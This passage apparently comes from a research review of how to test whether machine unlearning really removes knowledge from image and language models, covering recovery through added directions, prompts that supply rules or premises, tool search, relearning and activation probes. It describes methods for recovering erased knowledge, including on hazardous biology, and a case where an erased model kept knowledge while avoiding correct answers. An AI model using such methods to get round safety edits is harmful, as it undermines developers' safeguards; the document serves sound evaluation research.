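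Weak recovery of the other styles doesn't show that the edits removed them more thoroughly. When the researchers instead added the plain average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without picking out features, they recovered 9 of the 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. The sparse direction had recovered none of these. The recovered images had the brushwork but not the composition.

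### Three explanations for the same cat

The added direction comes from the original model, so it may have supplied the cat. In an early version of the experiment, Shi and colleagues added the cat direction to a model edited with ESD-x and asked for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. The prompts didn't mention cats, so the direction clearly caused the model to draw them. It is harder to say whether the direction also supplied the information about how to draw a cat.

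The researchers leave three explanations open. The edit may have weakened the signal for cats, in which case the direction strengthens it again. The edit may have blocked the path from the prompt to the picture at one point, and the direction may take effect after that point. Or the model may assemble something catlike from the information in the direction. On the first two explanations, the erased model kept most of its ability to draw cats, while on the third, much of the recovered content came from the original model.

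The direction is the same everywhere in the picture, so it cannot specify where the eyes go or where the cat ends and the street begins. The model has to supply that structure. Some outputs were only cat fur filling the frame, as one would expect if the direction supplied a texture and the model added no structure. But when three people judged a sample of images made after the UCE edit, they found that 10 of 20 showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control. This result makes the first two explanations more plausible for this edit, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model that had learned to arrange a dog's face could probably arrange a cat's as well.

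A separate model that never learned the concept would not help much here, because two networks trained separately arrange their activations differently, and a direction from one has no particular meaning in the other. A tester could instead invent an animal, train a copy of a model to draw it, extract the direction from the copy and add it to the original model. If the invented animal appeared, the direction must have supplied what was specific to it. The same check would work for learned words.

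### Adding only noise

The test that gives the model the least information adds fresh random noise to the array after each step. Lu and colleagues tried seven amounts of noise and kept the image that best matched the concept's name. Random noise contains no information about churches, so the tester contributes only the prompt and the choice of one image from seven, which supplies less than three bits of information.

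With this test, recognition rose from 4.4 to 21.9 per cent after UCE and from 1.0 to 27.7 per cent after ESD-u. The content must have come almost entirely from the models, which is good evidence of avoidance. The extra noise may have contributed less than the repeated attempts. If an ordinary request succeeds 4.4 per cent of the time, seven independent attempts give a 27 per cent chance of at least one success, which would account for the whole UCE result. For ESD-u the same calculation gives only 7 per cent, so the noise probably helped there. A comparison with the best of seven ordinary images would show how much the noise added.

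Shi and colleagues ran a similar test with 24 settings. The default setting recovered the concept in 4 per cent of cases on average, and the best of the 24 in 39 per cent. They first had to discard nearly uniform images, including all-black ones that a detector had scored as successes. For cats, the best of 24 succeeded in every case after ESD-x but in only 8 per cent after UCE. Ordinary prompts had already shown a similar gap, with 37 per cent of usable cases failing the researchers' check for suppression after ESD-x and 3 per cent after UCE. The sparse direction's recovery rates in the first experiment were similar, at 74 and 76 per cent. The UCE model hardly ever draws a cat by chance, but it often draws one when the tester supplies the direction.

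## Testing what a language model does with knowledge supplied in its prompt

A prompt can supply part of what an edit removed from a language model, much as a seed or an added direction can for an image model. Because the prompt is text, the tester can read exactly what she supplied. A success is still hard to interpret, because language models are good at using whatever is in the prompt, including information they never learned.

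Shumailov and colleagues call it *ununlearning* when a prompt supplies knowledge that a model has lost or never had. But *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar-sounding term, "in-context knowledge unlearning", for a different process, in which a model is trained to answer "forgot" about any fact that the prompt marks as one to forget.

### What the ununlearning argument proves

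In their tiger and zebra example, Shumailov and colleagues call the basic features *axioms* and the animals defined from them *theorems*. Unlearning deletes a theorem but leaves the axioms, so a user can restate the theorem in a prompt. If M is the original model, M̂ the erased model and X̂ the questions about the removed material, they claim that for some prompt

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

Even a model that meets the standard of exact unlearning may still do what the developer wanted to prevent. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", infers from the same standard that an unlearned model has to lose a capability only to the extent that a retrained model lacks it. On this view, ununlearning shows that the developer chose a goal unlearning can't reach, not that the unlearning was defective. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also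 need to filter the model's inputs and outputs, although they expect these filters to have limits too.

They ran no experiment, so they don't show how often real models make the inference, how long the definition has to be or how much the user must already know. They accept that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description alone. The answers surely depend on what the developer removed. Three features are enough for the tiger. An invented author's birthplace doesn't follow from anything else the model knows, so the prompt has to state it, and then the model only repeats it. Many practical skills probably fall in between, because a person could describe them in a prompt but would first have to understand them quite well. The argument is most worrying when a short prompt that a layperson could write restores a great deal of what was removed.

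### Four kinds of help

Papers on this subject often treat very different kinds of help as the same. To see the differences, suppose a researcher invents a language called Velmari and writes a textbook for it. The original model trains on the textbook, and the never-trained model gets the same training without it. Velmari nouns form the plural by doubling their first syllable, so *moru* becomes *momoru*. Some real languages do something similar, so even the never-trained model has some relevant knowledge.

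The tester asks for the plurals of Velmari nouns and puts one of the following in the prompt.

- *The answer.* The prompt states that the plural of *moru* is *momoru*, then asks for the plural of *moru*. The model has to copy.
- *The rule.* The prompt states that nouns double their first syllable, then asks about a noun it hasn't mentioned. The model has to apply a definition.
- *Examples of other cases.* The prompt lists eight nouns with their plurals and doesn't state the rule. The model has to find the pattern and extend it to a new noun.
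- *Premises.* The prompt states that verbs double their first syllable to show repeated action, and that nouns form the plural in the way verbs show repetition. The model has to combine the two facts to get the rule, then apply it.

The last kind is the easiest for a tester to overlook, because no single sentence in the prompt reveals the knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge may seem gone when a tester asks for it in one way but still be recoverable through related facts or several steps of inference. Its benchmark covers six types of multi-step reasoning.

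The table gives invented scores, as percentages of correct plurals, for the original model, the never-trained model and three erased models that different methods might produce.

| The prompt supplies | Original | Never-trained | Erased A | Erased B | Erased C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The answer | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 12 |
| The rule | 98 | 90 | 89 | 96 | 8 |
| Eight examples | 97 | 60 | 62 | 92 | 5 |
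| Premises | 96 | 45 | 44 | 88 | 3 |

Model A's score rises from 3 to 89 per cent when the prompt states the rule. The never-trained model gains just as much, so the rule and the model's general skill account for the whole recovery. Someone who compared Model A only with the original would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed. Shumailov and colleagues describe this kind of recovery, which a better unlearning method would not prevent.

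Model B is almost indistinguishable from A when the prompt supplies nothing. With eight examples, B scores 92 per cent, while a model that knows only what the examples show scores 60. B's residual score is (92 − 60) / (97 − 60), or 86 per cent, so it still has most of the knowledge, and the examples helped it to use that knowledge. The copying test can't detect this because every model that works normally passes it, which makes the denominator of the residual score zero.

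Model C often fails to repeat a word in its prompt, while the never-trained model succeeds almost every time. The edit has either damaged the model or taught it to avoid Velmari. The tester can find out which by running the test again with a second invented language that none of the models has seen. If C handles that language normally, it is avoiding Velmari in particular.

The second language is also useful when a never-trained model isn't available. The original model's score on an unfamiliar language of the same difficulty estimates how well a model that lacks the knowledge can do with only the prompt and general skill. With real subjects, it is hard to find one that is both unfamiliar and equally difficult.

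### Rebuilding an algorithm from hints

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a harmless test with graded levels of help. They took 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, and trained three small open models to stop revealing each one. After this training, an average of 90 to 96 per cent of the models' answers to direct questions revealed nothing about the algorithm. The models then had to write programs for problems that needed the algorithm, under a time limit meant to rule out slower methods. They could run code, and when a program failed, a second copy of the retrained model commented on the errors.

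Each prompt contained either no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language. The model has to derive the algorithm from the problem when it gets no hint, but with the full explanation it only has to apply the procedure it was given. The table shows the average share of attempts that succeeded.

| Erased model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
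|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

There were nine algorithms that none of the models recovered without a hint, although the original versions of the lower two had solved almost all the tasks. One of the nine was the algorithm that reverses the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found it without a hint or with a general one, but succeeded every time with the full explanation. In that case the model evidently got the algorithm from the prompt and used its own ability to turn instructions into code.

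The successes without hints are harder to interpret. The Thinking model solved the Dijkstra tasks in 55.5 per cent of attempts, but it may have either worked out the method or remembered it when prompted by the problem. Because some knowledge may have survived the unlearning, Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as a rough upper bound on reinvention. For a tester who wants to measure removal, the same rate may overstate how much knowledge survived, because some of the successes may be reinvention. The two could be separated only by comparison with a model that had never seen the algorithms, which Zhao and colleagues judged too expensive to train.

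Failure without hints is also weak evidence of removal. In another experiment, the researchers left the models' weights unchanged and only blocked the models from writing tokens related to the algorithm's name. Recovery rates fell by 19 to 39 per cent. The models had lost no knowledge, but they seem to have relied on the name to retrieve it. A stronger model would presumably derive more of the algorithms than these did, so a developer can't assume that such a result will hold for the next model.

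### Prompts that add no facts

If a prompt contains no information about the subject and the model still produces the removed knowledge, that knowledge must have come from the weights. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, came close to testing this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Meta's Llama 3 scored 66.9 per cent before unlearning with NPO and 24.9 per cent after, about what guessing among four options would give. When they asked the unlearned model to reconsider each answer, without saying whether it was right, its score rose to 47.8 per cent.

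When asked to reconsider, the erased model changed only 26 per cent of its answers, yet its score rose by 22.9 points, so at least 88 per cent of the changes were from a wrong answer to the right one. A model that switched at random to one of the other three options would move from a wrong answer to the right one at most a third of the time. The original model changed 31 per cent of its answers, and its score fell slightly. The erased model's pattern is hard to explain unless it still had much of the knowledge and had learned to avoid the right option at first.

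After NPO, Zephyr, another open model, changed only about 1 per cent of its answers in response to the same request. When Pan and Wang told it that an answer was wrong and ruled that option out, it chose correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Ruling out one of four options supplies about 0.4 bits of information, so the tester again contributed very little. Llama 3 after RMU scored only 37 per cent under the same conditions. It rarely revised its answers even when told they were wrong, so Pan and Wang suspect that RMU had made it rigid in this subject area rather than erased more knowledge.

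They also let a simulated user chat with the erased model before asking the test question. Earlier questions raised Llama 3's score even when they were about sociology and in a different format, but they raised Zephyr's score only when they were also multiple choice. A tester who gives the model examples should therefore include a control with equally long examples on an unrelated subject. Otherwise she may attribute an effect to the content of her examples when any conversation would have produced it.

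### Models that never read the material

The never-trained model in the Velmari test has some real counterparts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compare language models trained only on text from before 1931 with models of the same design trained on the modern web. They gave both kinds programming problems in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and included a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

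The older-text models solved far fewer of the problems than the modern ones, and every correct program they wrote was a single line or a small change to something in the prompt. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding line and replaced a plus sign with a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that it had some understanding of inverse functions, which seems fair, though the prompt supplied the rest of the line.

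This shows that a model can succeed from examples without any earlier training in the subject, though the amount of success may be small. However, some later text must have got through the date filter, because the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind for a safety question. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to between 8 and 10 per cent of documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a trained classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation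 as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on questions that experts had written as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of these right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and tests of their general abilities showed no loss.

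The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This task is close to copying, since the questions were designed so that a careful reader could find the answers in the abstract. The experiment shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a document in its prompt, but it doesn't test whether the model could derive dangerous knowledge from harmless premises.

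For comparison, they trained other models on the full, unfiltered data and then applied *circuit breaking*, further training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on the unwanted subject. Circuit breaking suppressed these models' answers even when the prompt contained the abstract. If in-context rederivation were the only test, circuit breaking would appear to have removed knowledge that filtering left in place.

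Further training reversed the ranking. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the protection provided by circuit breaking quickly disappeared, while the filtered models, which could use the supplied text, still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also substantially resisted training directly on the unwanted subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards of the circuit-breaking kind had withstood. So the circuit-broken models still had most of what they needed to recover the knowledge, even though they couldn't use it when it was supplied in the prompt.

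Combining the two methods gave the filtered models some protection against supplied text, but no model resisted an attacker who first trained it on the subject and then put the relevant abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if the text is easy to find, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little danger. That depends on how hard the text is to understand, and an abstract that answers a multiple-choice question contains far less than a usable method would.

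### When the model is supposed to use the text

A model that can't use what a user gives it is often a nuisance. A publisher may want a developer to remove a book from a model's weights, but a reader who owns the book may paste in a chapter and ask for a summary. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) call the ability to use supplied material *contextual utility* and argue that unlearning should preserve it when the material is protected but harmless.

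Researchers asked a model each question about TOFU's invented authors twice, once on its own and once with the correct answer in the prompt as context. Another model judged whether each response was right. A good result is a low score without the answer in the prompt and a high score with it. Any model that can read but was never trained on these invented authors should get this result, because answering with the context is mostly copying.

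All six unlearning methods tested reduced contextual utility. On Google's small Gemma model, the loss ranged from 15.5 to 100 per cent of the score before unlearning. Even when the prompt contained the answer, the model edited with RMU produced strings such as "denden'den'dendenden". RMU had scrambled the activations for these authors whether the facts came from memory or from the prompt. This is an example of Erased C in the Velmari table. It counts against RMU if the standard is how a retrained model would behave, even though RMU had the best results in the ordinary test.

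Peng and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the training objective:

C = average over (q, c) of KL( p_w(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question about the material to be forgotten and c is the context that answers it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, p_w, differ from those of the original model, p_orig, and is zero when they agree. The new term rewards the model for responding as the original did when the context is present, while the rest of the objective still discourages it from answering without the context. The table shows the judged scores, from 0 to 1, before and after adding the term. The UNDIAL method trains the model towards altered answers without directly penalizing the correct ones.

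| Model and method | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The large change for RMU shows that a method can block recall while leaving the model able to use knowledge in its prompt. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the test, though, because the added term trains the model on the same questions with the same contexts. Peng and colleagues also tried longer and noisier contexts, and ones with contradictory statements. Scores fell, but the adjusted models still did much better than the unadjusted ones.

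The remedy may also have a drawback that the averages hide. With NPO, the score without context rose by 0.06 on both models. When choosing the new term's weight, Peng and colleagues allowed this score to differ from the unadjusted model's by up to 0.06, so both NPO results are at the limit. They acknowledge that more contextual utility can mean slightly weaker forgetting. One reason may be that the new term uses the original model's responses as its target, and that model still retains information about the authors. If a context gives only part of the answer, the original may add the rest from what it learned in training, and the new term would train the erased model to do the same. A model never trained on that information would be a safer target, but a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning.

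UNDIAL's good score with context is less impressive than it looks. Without context, it still scored higher than a model retrained without the forgotten authors, so some of its correct answers with context may have come from knowledge it retained from training rather than from the prompt.

### Looking the answer up

Many language models now use tools such as web search or a document database, so the user doesn't have to supply the text. The model writes a query, and a program runs it and adds the results to the prompt. The model then interprets these results, which supply the facts.

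Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested this with questions about famous people and about the Harry Potter books. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by how much of the reference answer's wording it contained. The last column shows the effect of a second round of training meant to stop the model from looking up what it should have forgotten.

| Questions and model | Original, no tools | Original, tools | NPO, no tools | NPO, tools | NPO and second round, tools |
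|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, Qwen3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

In two of the three rows, the erased model with tools scored higher than the original model without them, most clearly in the last row (32.9 compared with 17.7). Most of that score must have come from the search results, since the original model scored so much lower without them. The recovery therefore reflects the model and tools together. It is very poor evidence that NPO left the knowledge in the weights, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it did. They had no never-trained model, but one would probably have scored about as well as the original with the same tools.

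On the Harry Potter questions, Qwen3-4B scored 13.5 points lower after NPO, even though both versions could search. The original model may have added facts from memory that the search didn't find, or NPO may have made the model worse at using text about the books, as Peng and colleagues would predict. Putting the same passages directly into both models' prompts would help separate these explanations, because the results would no longer depend on each model's choice of query.

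The second round of training uses rewards. As the model practises with simulated tools, it gains one point for a safe refusal, loses half a point for searching for the forbidden subject even if it finds nothing, and loses two points for revealing the answer. It also practises ordinary tool use so that it doesn't learn to avoid tools entirely. On the questions about famous people, this training lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 the model had scored without tools. Its score on neighbouring facts, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

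Chen and colleagues had in mind developers who release a model and can't control which tools other people connect to it. The training gives those developers a useful barrier, but Chen and colleagues expect it to fail sometimes when search results state the answer plainly or differ from those in the simulation. The training also makes the model less like one that was never trained on the forgotten person, which would look that person up as readily as anyone else. To refuse selectively, the model has to recognise questions about that person, so the second round of training gives it something new to remember about them.

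## Testing whether the knowledge can be read from internal activations

A model that refuses a question or answers it wrongly may still have computed the right answer. A tester can check this by training a *probe*, a small classifier or decoder that takes the model's activations as input. A probe can detect knowledge that no prompt brings out, but the tester trains it on the right answers, so it may have learned them from that training instead of reading them from the model.

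### A linear probe and its controls

A linear probe turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b, while the model stays fixed. Suppose a probe distinguishes forest animals from grassland animals, as in the okapi example, and the layer has only two activations. Training gives weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A sentence about one animal produces the activations 1.2 and 0.4. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a forest probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe picks forest. For activations of 0.3 and 0.9, the total is −0.8 and the forest probability is 0.31, so it picks grassland.

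Real layers have thousands of activations. With 4,096 of them, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on 300 sentences, including random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out items is informative. The tester should hold out whole subjects, not just sentences. If okapis appear in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn from the labels to match "okapi" with "forest", and it can then classify the test sentences correctly even if the activations encode only which animal is mentioned.

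Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this kind of learning. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe's own learning. They call the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones *selectivity*, and they found that probes with extra layers often had low selectivity.

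Training the same probe on an untrained model shows whether the input gives the answer away, which a test with random labels doesn't. For example, a sentence about an okapi slipping between trees gives away that okapis live in forests.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, show how much such controls can change a result. They tested whether a linear probe could identify memorised text, such as the MIT software licence, from a language model's activations. They trained the probe to tell memorised texts from paraphrases that the model couldn't recite, and always tested it on a text left out of training. As a control, they trained a probe to tell apart two unmemorised paraphrases of the same text. In the middle layers of two of their three models, the control probe was about 70 and 80 per cent accurate, so they subtracted its accuracy from the main result.

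After the subtraction, Pythia-70M, a small open model, had an average advantage of 32 percentage points on seven texts. The same network with random weights had an advantage of 19 points, although it had memorised nothing, so nearly three fifths of the average advantage appeared without training. The later layers give better evidence. In the last layer, the trained model's advantage was 24 points and the random network's was −4.

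### A class the network had never seen

Yong and colleagues also trained probes on their ten-class photograph classifiers, where the forgotten class was aeroplanes. They froze each network, gave it a new linear output layer, and trained that layer on all 50,000 training pictures with their original labels, including 5,000 pictures of aeroplanes.

| Network | Aeroplanes recognised at the output | Aeroplanes recognised by the probe | Other classes recognised by the probe |
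|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

After Amnesiac unlearning, the network labelled no aeroplanes correctly, but the probe identified 74.7 per cent of them from its activations. The probe also identified 45.1 per cent from the activations of the network retrained without aeroplanes. Random guessing among the ten classes would identify 10 per cent.

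The retrained network had learned to tell birds, ships and lorries apart, so it must have had activations that respond to wings, metal hulls and open sky. None of these is specific to aeroplanes, but 5,000 labelled examples are enough for a probe to find a combination that often picks out aeroplanes. The retrained network also started from weights trained on a different set of a hundred classes, which gave the probe additional general features to combine. The 45.1 per cent therefore comes from general vision and the tester's labels, and is the right baseline for the other rows. Above that baseline, Amnesiac kept 56 per cent of the original's advantage over the retrained network, and SCRUB, which trains a network to disagree with the original only on the forgotten class, kept 2 per cent. POUR-P kept the most, 72 per cent, although its designers meant it to change the activations themselves.

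The researchers scored the probe on aeroplane pictures that it had also trained on. With 512 activations and 50,000 pictures, the probe had little capacity to memorise individual pictures, so the overlap probably matters less than it would for a language model. They report only one probe score for retraining, without the spread across several retrained networks, so we can't tell whether SCRUB's 0.9-point difference is more than normal variation between networks. The gaps of 25 points or more are much less likely to be due to that variation.

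SCRUB did less well on other measures. After SCRUB was applied, a network's activations on aeroplanes had a similarity of only 0.52 to those of retrained networks, compared with 0.80 between the retrained networks themselves. On a larger network with a hundred classes, SCRUB failed even when judged by the output, as the network still recognised the forgotten class 68 per cent of the time.

The probe and the relearning test also give conflicting results for Amnesiac. The probe read the class more easily from Amnesiac networks than from SSD networks, but only the SSD networks relearned it from five pictures. The probe used a thousand times as many labelled aeroplanes. A class that is easy to read with many labels can evidently still be hard to restore with a few.

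### When no linear probe can work

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear probing must fail. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activations:

E[h | class k] = E[h] for every class k

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, such as the ones testers normally use to train probes. One half of the proof is short. If the average activations are equal across classes, a linear probe's score, w·h + b, has the same average c in every class. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at the average score, so a probe that ignores the activations and always gives the score c does at least as well. LEACE is a formula for the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that makes the averages equal.

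The result applies to loss and may not hold for accuracy. Suppose an activation is −1 for nine in ten grassland sentences and 9 for the tenth, with the signs reversed for forest sentences. Both groups average zero, but a threshold at zero sorts 90 per cent of the sentences correctly. Ordinary training wouldn't find that threshold, because the few large errors would raise the loss too much.

Nonlinear decoding can succeed where linear decoding fails. If an activation is always 0 for grassland and equally often −2 or 2 for forest, both averages are again zero and no threshold sorts more than three quarters of the sentences correctly. Squaring the activation separates the two classes perfectly. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they could recover the distinction after LEACE had removed it from one layer. The tester also has to name the classes in advance, which is easy for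 forest and grassland but much harder for everything a model knows about virology.

### A decoder for every layer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much information a language model's last layer of activations, R, can hold that never reaches the output. All four researchers had also worked on *Leak@k*, the study of repeated sampling.

Suppose that moving the activations along some direction v raises every token's score by nearly the same amount. The probabilities hardly change, because only differences between scores affect them. Let ε be the largest remaining difference, μ the average position along v for each possible answer S, and τ² the variance of the noise around that position. The theorem gives two limits on *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

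I(S; R) ≥ ½ · log(1 + N(μ) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here Z is the next token and C is the text so far. N(μ) measures spread and equals the variance when μ is normally distributed. With a variance of 15, τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the activations contain at least 2 bits of information about the answer, while the output contains at most about 0.002 bits.

The limits don't fit a real language model very well. The theorem assumes noise that is independent of the text so far, but a language model computes its activations from that text, so the same text always gives the same activations. The second quantity also leaves out everything the text so far determines. In an ordinary model it is zero whether the model has forgotten the answer or gives it correctly every time, so it can't measure forgetting.

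Yong and colleagues give a simpler proof that activations can hold information that doesn't affect the outputs. They take a retrained network and, for forgotten items only, add to its activations a vector that the output layer multiplies to zero. The outputs stay exactly the same, but a linear probe can detect the difference. Experiments are still needed to show whether unlearning methods leave such information behind.

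For each layer of the model, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a copy of the output layer to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained these decoders on 80 per cent of the question–answer pairs and tested them on the rest. On TOFU's invented authors, almost all the unlearning methods leaked more through the decoders than through the model's own output. On news articles, the models' own outputs reproduced almost nothing word for word, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers.

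These decoders were large enough to learn a great deal by themselves. The TOFU model was a version of Llama with 2,048 activations per layer and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each decoder had roughly 260 million weights. The researchers trained each decoder on 320 answers about 20 authors and tested it on 80 more. They describe splitting the data by question–answer pair, not by author. If the split was random, about 16 of each author's 20 questions were in the training set. A training answer that mentions an author's detective novels would help the decoder with a held-out question about that author's genre, even if the model had forgotten both facts. Testing on held-out questions rules out word-for-word memorising by the decoder, but it doesn't rule out the decoder learning from related answers.

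The obvious control is to train the same decoders on a model that was never trained on the erased material, but the study compares the erased models only with the original. In one of its news examples, models edited with three methods gave wrong years for a stag party that the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted for Elton John and David Furnish, while decoders at layer 28 gave the right one, 2005. But the couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, and Llama 2's earlier training data very likely included it before the researchers trained the model on the article. A decoder might therefore have found the same year in a model never trained on the article.

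The decoders also ranked the methods differently from earlier probes. On hazardous biology, RMU had looked robust to linear probes that chose among four answers, but a decoder that wrote the answer out recovered more from models trained with RMU than from those trained with NPO or SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can miss what a model retains. However, their decoder also applies a linear map to the activations at each token, so the difference more likely comes from training the decoder on full answers and from the model's lower layers, which process the part of the answer written so far before each new token is decoded.

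### Information that two models share

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the original and the erased model directly. Let Y record whether a text belongs to the forget set, and let B and U be the original and the erased model's activations for that text. *Redundant information* is what either model's activations reveal about Y without help from the other's. The total for each model is then

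I(Y; B) = (information only in B) + (redundant information)

I(Y; U) = (information only in U) + (redundant information)

They call the redundant part *residual knowledge* and the part only in B *unlearned knowledge*. To estimate the redundant part, they train one linear probe on each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. They then subtract the probes' average loss from the uncertainty in Y, which is one bit if half the texts belong to the forget set. The table gives their results for Llama on TOFU, to which this report adds the sum of the two parts.

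| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | – | 0.002 | – |

By the first equation, the sum is all the information the original model's activations contain about Y. Unlearning can't change that, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89. The estimates must therefore contain large errors. The 0.26-bit spread is larger than the difference in residual knowledge between NPO and RMU. Goel and colleagues say that their estimate is a lower bound, which may explain some of the spread.

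The original model learned about all 200 authors in the same way, before researchers chose which ones it should forget, so a probe can identify the chosen authors only by learning from the labels who they are. The residual score therefore shows that both models' activations distinguish these authors from the others, but it does not show that the erased model knows where they were born.

The near-zero score for retraining suggests that the measure detects some effect of training on the forget set. The score is still a little surprising, because the retrained model is given the same names in its prompts but was trained only on the other authors, and a probe might be expected to pick up that difference. Residual knowledge also predicted which erased models were easy to attack. For Llama, its correlation with the success of an attack that further trained the model on harmless text was 0.60, compared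 with 0.41 for a standard test of whether a model had trained on a text. So the score is probably useful as a warning sign, even if the number of bits isn't reliable.

RMU had the lowest residual score here but leaked the most through the decoders on hazardous biology. Both results could be right, because information about whether a question belongs to the forget set is different from information about its answer.

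### Removing the signal without removing the knowledge

Even with perfect controls, a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, also uses that information. They found the directions from which linear classifiers could read a property, removed them from the activations, and ran the rest of the model on the result. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing information about parts of speech made BERT's predictions much worse, but removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, even though a probe had read that quite well too. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on a property.

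Rupa and Andy ran a similar test on memorised text. They removed the one direction that their probe used at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. The memorisation signal at that layer fell from 64 points to 16, but the model still recited the texts. Its log-probability for them fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, so each token became at most about 11 per cent less likely on average. A developer who removed this direction could report that a probe had lost most of its signal, even though the model could still recite the licence. The signal partly recovered by the sixth layer, so the network seems to rebuild it from other activations.

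They then trained the model so that memorised texts and their paraphrases would look alike along the probe's direction, retraining the probe every 25 steps as the direction moved. This method, probe-geometry alignment, reduced recitation. The log-probability of memorised text fell by 3.25 nats per token, making each token about 26 times less likely on average, while the model became modestly worse on other text. But a new probe that averaged the activations over the whole text, instead of reading only the last token, still distinguished memorised texts from paraphrases with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy in the middle layers.

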